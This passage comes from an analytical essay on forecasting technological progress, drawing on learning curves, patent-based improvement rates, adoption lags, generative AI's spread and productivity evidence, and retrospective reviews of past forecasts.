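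The Second World War helps separate the effect of output on costs from the effect of time, because governments ordered weapons for reasons unrelated to their falling cost, and output jumped. In a 2022 study of American wartime production, François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer attributed about half of the fall in costs to output and half to the passage of time. If the same split held for integrated circuits, a circuit would have cost about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much without government orders up to 1965, instead of the 1.7 to 2.2 times that the learning curve alone implies.

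Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They treated the yearly change in cost (on a logarithmic scale) as a steady trend plus random shocks. In its simplest form, the result is:

expected squared error = *K*² × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

Here *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, *t* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The *t* term comes from new shocks accumulating, and the *t*²/*m* term comes from error in estimating the trend. The table applies the formula to figures from *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), which tested learning-curve forecasts on 51 technologies.

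| Technology | Fall in cost per doubling of output | Forecast cost after ten years (start = 100) | Range with about a two-in-three chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 44% | 0.7 | 0.3–1.6 |
| Solar panels | 23% | 30 | 17–51 |
| Primary aluminium | 13% | 80 | 60–107 |
| Wind turbines | 5% | 68 | 57–82 |

The rates at which technologies get cheaper differ by much more than the uncertainty about any one rate. A forecaster could be badly wrong about how fast transistors would get cheaper and still be right that their price would fall far faster than that of aluminium, which might not fall at all.

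These tests make the method look better than it is, however. Lafond and colleagues concede that their data come from published learning curves, not a representative sample, and that much of the data covers chemicals. They also started from a set of technologies that had all improved significantly. This would have excluded American reactors, whose costs rose, and products that manufacturers abandoned after a few years.

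Past trends are also least useful for new technologies, which have short records. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a paper on machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, points out that analysts must decide whether experience with one version of a technology lowers the cost of rival versions. Suppose that manufacturers have built 1,000 machines, 500 of each of two designs, and cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling of the total built. If experience with one design does nothing for the other, each has had one fewer doubling than a single design would have had, and costs 25 percent more.

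### How connected the parts are

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, tried to explain why learning rates differ, so that engineers might estimate a rate from a design. In their model, a technology consists of parts, and people improve it by trial and error:

1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find every part whose cost changes along with it.
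3. Give all of those parts new, random costs.
4. Keep the change if their total cost is lower, and undo it otherwise.

Suppose a part's new cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and every part now costs 0.1. If a part can change on its own, one attempt in 10 succeeds. If two parts must change together, only one attempt in 50 lowers their total cost, and if three must, about one in 220 does. Successes also become rarer as the cost falls. After many attempts, the cost follows a learning curve with the exponent

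*b* = 1/(*γ* × *d*)

where *d* is the design complexity, or the number of parts that must change together, and *γ* measures how hard it is to improve a single part. In the example *γ* is 1. Cost then falls by 50 percent with each doubling of attempts if *d* is 1, by 21 percent if *d* is 3 and by 7 percent if *d* is 10.

In a real design, some parts have more connections than others. A part's cost may change when engineers alter any of several connected parts, so its progress depends on whichever of those changes affects the fewest other parts. The part that is hardest to improve limits how fast the whole technology improves. If there is only one such part, the technology's cost falls in occasional large steps, because successes on that part are rare and each one matters a lot.

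The model gives another reason why modular designs such as the Altair's improve quickly. Changing one part of them affects few others, whereas a new reactor coolant affects the fuel, the pipes and the safety systems. McNerney and colleagues suggested testing the idea by comparing engineers' diagrams of real designs with measured learning rates, but did not do so. The test would be difficult because nobody can measure *γ* directly. The model also assumes that engineers try changes at random, and it allows costs only to fall, so it can't explain the rising costs of American reactors.

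### Which patents others build on

Patents can be used to estimate how fast a technology improves when there is no long record of its costs. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) sorted US patents into 1,757 technologies. Patents cite earlier patents, forming a network in which a patent is more central, roughly, when more chains of citations run through it. Earlier work at MIT had measured how fast 30 technologies improved. The team used those 30 to relate a technology's rate of improvement to the average centrality of its patents, then predicted rates for all the others.

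The predicted rates of improvement ranged from 1.9 to 228.8 percent a year, or from 2 to 216 percent in the version published in 2021. The predicted rate was 14 percent for combustion engines, about 43 percent for semiconductor devices and about 114 percent for packet switching. More than 80 percent of technologies had predicted rates below 25 percent, the rate at which performance doubles in about three years. The number of patents in a field was a poor guide to how fast it improved, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*.

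Nobody has checked most of these predictions. The 30 measured technologies account for less than 15 percent of US patents. The technologies with the highest predicted rates are mainly software, and Anuraag Singh himself says that people have rarely measured software performance over long periods. The method also needs patents, so it could not have been used to predict anything about packet switching in 1965, when Davies had just proposed his network. It would also miss inventions that nobody patented, such as TCP/IP. The researchers have a commercial interest in the method because they founded a company to develop it.

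### Small units, long lags and factory motors

A 2020 study by Charlie Wilson, Arnulf Grubler and colleagues compared energy technologies by unit size, from household appliances to power stations. Those sold in small, cheap units spread faster, had steeper learning curves and were less risky to invest in than those sold in large, expensive ones.

Arithmetic explains much of this. Ten gigawatts is ten large reactors or 25 million solar panels of 400 watts each. Going from the first reactor to the tenth takes just over three doublings of output, while going from the first panel to the 25 millionth takes almost 25. If each doubling cut the cost by 20 percent, the last reactor would cost about half as much as the first, and the last panel about 0.4 percent as much. A buyer can also try one small unit and stop there. However, the study found only correlations, and small units can't meet some needs,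 such as long-distance flight.

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries, using data from 1820 to 2003, and estimated that countries first used a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The lag was shorter for newer inventions. It was about half a century for electricity, less than 20 years for personal computers and less than ten for the internet. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries now get new technologies much sooner after rich ones, but the gap in how intensively people use them has widened, so first use is a poor sign of how much a technology will eventually matter.

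*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, explains one reason electric motors were slow to spread in factories. Power stations began selling electricity in New York and London in the early 1880s. By 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. Owners packed machines close to the shafts, often on several floors, and had to turn the whole system even to run one machine. At first many factories replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines on one floor in the order of the work,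 and stop one without stopping the others. But this layout usually required a new building, and few owners would tear down a working factory to get one. They also needed architects and electricians who knew how to design such factories.

Factory productivity accelerated sharply in the 1920s, four decades after the first power stations, and David credited about half of the acceleration to the spread of these smaller motors. As Zeytoon-Nejad also notes, most of electricity's benefit arose in the industries that used it. Those industries first had to spend their own money on buildings, training and new ways of working.

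### Has AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

The first three rows of this table use US Census Bureau figures for households. The last row uses surveys of individual adults aged 18 to 64 by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming.

| Technology | Counting from | Share of Americans | Time to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity at home | 1882, New York's first central power station | 8% in 1907, 35% in 1920 | just over 40 years |
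| Personal computer at home | 1975, the Altair | 8% in 1984, 37% in 1997 | 25 years |
| Internet at home | 1991, public release of the web | 18% in 1997, 42% in 2000 | 10 years |
| Generative AI | November 2022, ChatGPT | 45% in August 2024, 55% in August 2025 | under 3 years |

Choosing other starting dates changes the gaps between the technologies but not their order. Bick and his colleagues count from the first mass-market product and put adoption after three years at 55 percent for generative AI, 30 percent for the internet (from 1995) and 20 percent for personal computers (from the IBM PC of 1981).

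OpenAI said on 29 September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide, about one person in seven. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, doubling about every eight months. Growth has since slowed to a doubling time of about 19 months, although the 2026 figure covers all of OpenAI's products, so it is not quite comparable.

The comparison is uneven because earlier technologies required people to buy and install something. A household that wanted electricity in 1907 had to live near a power line and pay to have the house wired. A computer cost well over a thousand dollars in the 1980s, and internet access required a computer, a modem and a monthly fee. ChatGPT was free and ran on phones and computers that people already owned, over connections they already paid for. Its spread depended on the technologies in the table's first three rows.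 It would be fairer to compare ChatGPT with other free programs on an existing network, such as Apache, which took about a year to become the most widely used web server.

The figures in the table also reflect very different amounts of use. A wired house used electricity every evening, whereas the AI figures include anyone who uses a chatbot, however rarely. Bick and colleagues estimate that American workers spent 5.7 percent of their working hours using generative AI in August 2025. Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals have. In a Census Bureau survey, the share of US firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in autumn 2023 to 9.7 percent in August 2025.

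Young and educated people with laptops also adopt such tools sooner. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) cites a study of one American university where AI spread 2.34 times as fast as standard models of adoption predict. Such growth may not continue. In the paper's own model, which links investment, supply and demand across related technologies, too much investment makes the market swing between boom and collapse. This result is theoretical and gives no date for a collapse.

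### Use is not productivity

Experiments show that AI can speed up particular jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant. Workers with access resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour, and the least experienced workers gained the most.

Gains across whole economies have been much harder to find. Bick and colleagues estimated from workers' reports that generative AI saved 1.6 percent of all American working hours in 2025. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations suited to chatbots and linked their answers to official pay records. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their time. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the researchers found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out an average effect larger than 1 percent.

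David's factories may explain why the two kinds of evidence differ. Giving a support worker an AI assistant is like replacing a workshop's steam engine with an electric motor but keeping the shafts. Reorganising a company around the new tool takes longer and may raise productivity much more. The savings may also turn out to be small, and two years of Danish data can't show whether they are small or only delayed. These studies cover tools from 2025 and earlier, before agents could routinely complete long tasks, so they are already a weak guide to how the tools of late 2026 affect productivity.

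### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a former nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to grade the accuracy of each forecast. By their average grades, about 45 percent had come true.

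About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields, which included defence, aerospace, health and materials. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and cheap worldwide communication. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. Albright attributes the difference between fields to the cost of computing, which was already falling steadily in 1967. Cheaper components also made experiments cheaper, so more people contributed, which kept costs falling.

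Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, notes that Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list, which suggests great overconfidence if they meant that this many would come true. He adds that nobody polled other experts in 1967, so we can't tell whether 45 percent accuracy was better than ordinary informed guessing. Many of the forecasts were also vague, and the judges often disagreed.

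Other reviews agree about computers but about little else. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a Defense Department project that checked 310 forecasts and found that those about computing and autonomous systems were the most accurate. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only two made a clear difference. Forecasts that used numerical methods were more accurate than those that relied on judgement, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

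*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and specialists did no better in their own fields than anyone else. People were also significantly worse at predicting the effects of a technology than the technology itself. Similarly, ARPA's planners were right that computers could share a network but wrong about what people would do with it.

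*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) examined 40 "breakthrough" technologies that MIT's *Technology Review* picked between 2001 and 2005. By 2015, four of them had annual sales above $10 billion. So did eight technologies the magazine had missed, including smartphones at $400 billion and cloud computing at $175 billion. Funk thinks the editors relied too much on university scientists and looked for new science. Most of the winners combined components that were already improving fast, such as processors, memory and internet connections. A forecaster could have asked what those components would make affordable in ten years.

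Funk's scoring can undervalue technologies that take a long time to mature. *Technology Review* picked natural language processing, the handling of ordinary language by computers, in 2001, and Funk recorded it as a modest success, with 2015 sales of $1 billion to $5 billion. ChatGPT appeared seven years later, so the magazine had picked a major technology two decades early.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Timing Technology* that technology predictions usually go wrong on timing rather than on the idea itself. Researchers at MIT's Media Lab in the 1980s foresaw much of the digital life of later decades, including pocket computers, but few of them got rich from it. People imagined virtual reality in the 1950s, more than half a century before computers and screens were good enough. Companies that sold pet food online in the 1990s went bankrupt, but others later made billions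 from the same idea. Marc Andreessen, who co-wrote the Mosaic browser, said in 2014 that the ideas of the 1990s were all correct and "just early".

Gwern concludes that correct foresight is nearly useless to an individual founder, who has to bet everything on one moment, but useful to society if many people keep retrying old ideas. In the earlier model of many cheap trials, this means that a trial's value depends on its date as well as its idea, so repeating a failed trial can be worthwhile. His evidence is a collection of striking stories about people he deliberately chose because they turned out to be right, and visionaries who were wrong are easier to forget.

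Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, looked for regularities in cases that the research group AI Impacts had collected. He describes four:

- The first version is almost always bad. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a short message and failed within three weeks.
- Improvement often speeds up after the first version. The brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every ten years before the laser, and about every six months for 15 years after it.
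- Smaller advances usually come shortly before the famous one.
- Experts disagree about what will work until somebody makes it work. Few of the people racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed.

The ARPANET, whose first login failed and which had early sceptics, fits the first and last of these patterns. But Korzekwa did not test the patterns statistically, and he put the chance that at least one is mostly wrong at about 50 percent. He had mainly studied cases that people had suggested as examples of sudden progress, which favours dramatic stories. The first nuclear weapon did not fit the first pattern, because a huge wartime project solved the practical problems before it tested anything. Chips did not fit the second, because their progress stayed smooth across several changes of technology.

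### Scoring four technologies in hindsight

The cases in the earlier sections suggest four features that might predict quick progress: cheap trials, freedom to try, an early guaranteed buyer, and the ability to use existing infrastructure. In this table, 2 means the feature helped the technology, 1 means its effect was mixed, and 0 means it hindered the technology.

| Feature | Integrated circuits | Internet | Aircraft | Nuclear power |
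|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per trial | 1: needed a company laboratory | 2: a few hours of programming, once connected | 2: about $1,000 for the Wrights | 0: tens of millions of dollars |
| Freedom to try | 2: cheap patent licences | 1: restricted until the 1990s | 2: open to anyone | 0: government permission needed |
| Early guaranteed buyer | 2: Air Force and NASA | 1: public money for the network, not its uses | 1: small US orders before 1917 | 2: US Navy |
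| Existing infrastructure | 2: fitted into electronic equipment | 2: telephone lines and office computers | 0: needed airfields and navigation aids | 1: used the power grid, needed a new fuel industry |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The totals rank the technologies in a plausible order, with chips and the internet ahead of aircraft, and nuclear power last. Nuclear power had as reliable a first buyer as chips did, so a reliable first buyer was evidently not enough to make a technology improve and spread quickly.

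The table scores a few chosen cases in hindsight, using features drawn from the same histories, so it proves very little. Many of the scores are also debatable. For example, early aircraft could land in a field, and European armies bought them in numbers before the First World War. Raising those two scores by a point each would put aircraft level with integrated circuits. The score also depends on which part of a technology is considered. For AI, training a leading model would get 0 for cost per trial, while trying out a new use for a finished model would get 2.

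Four cases are also too few to rule out luck. They can be ranked in 24 ways, so a feature that has no real influence and produces no ties would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the true order. Someone who considered 20 such features would have a 57 percent chance of finding at least one that matched.

A better test would score technologies before anyone knew how they had turned out. Researchers could draw 100 technologies at random from a list made for another purpose, such as the 1,757 groups of patents. Several people would score each technology separately on the four features, and the researchers would publish the scores alongside a forecast based only on the technology's past rate of improvement. Ten years later they would measure how far costs had fallen and what share of possible users had adopted each technology. With 100 technologies, a correlation of about 0.2 between score and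 outcome would be distinguishable from chance, but the features would be worth using only if they improved on the simple forecast. Drawing at random would bring in failures and dull successes that histories tend to leave out, such as machinery for removing hair and wrinkles, the slowest technology in the patent study.
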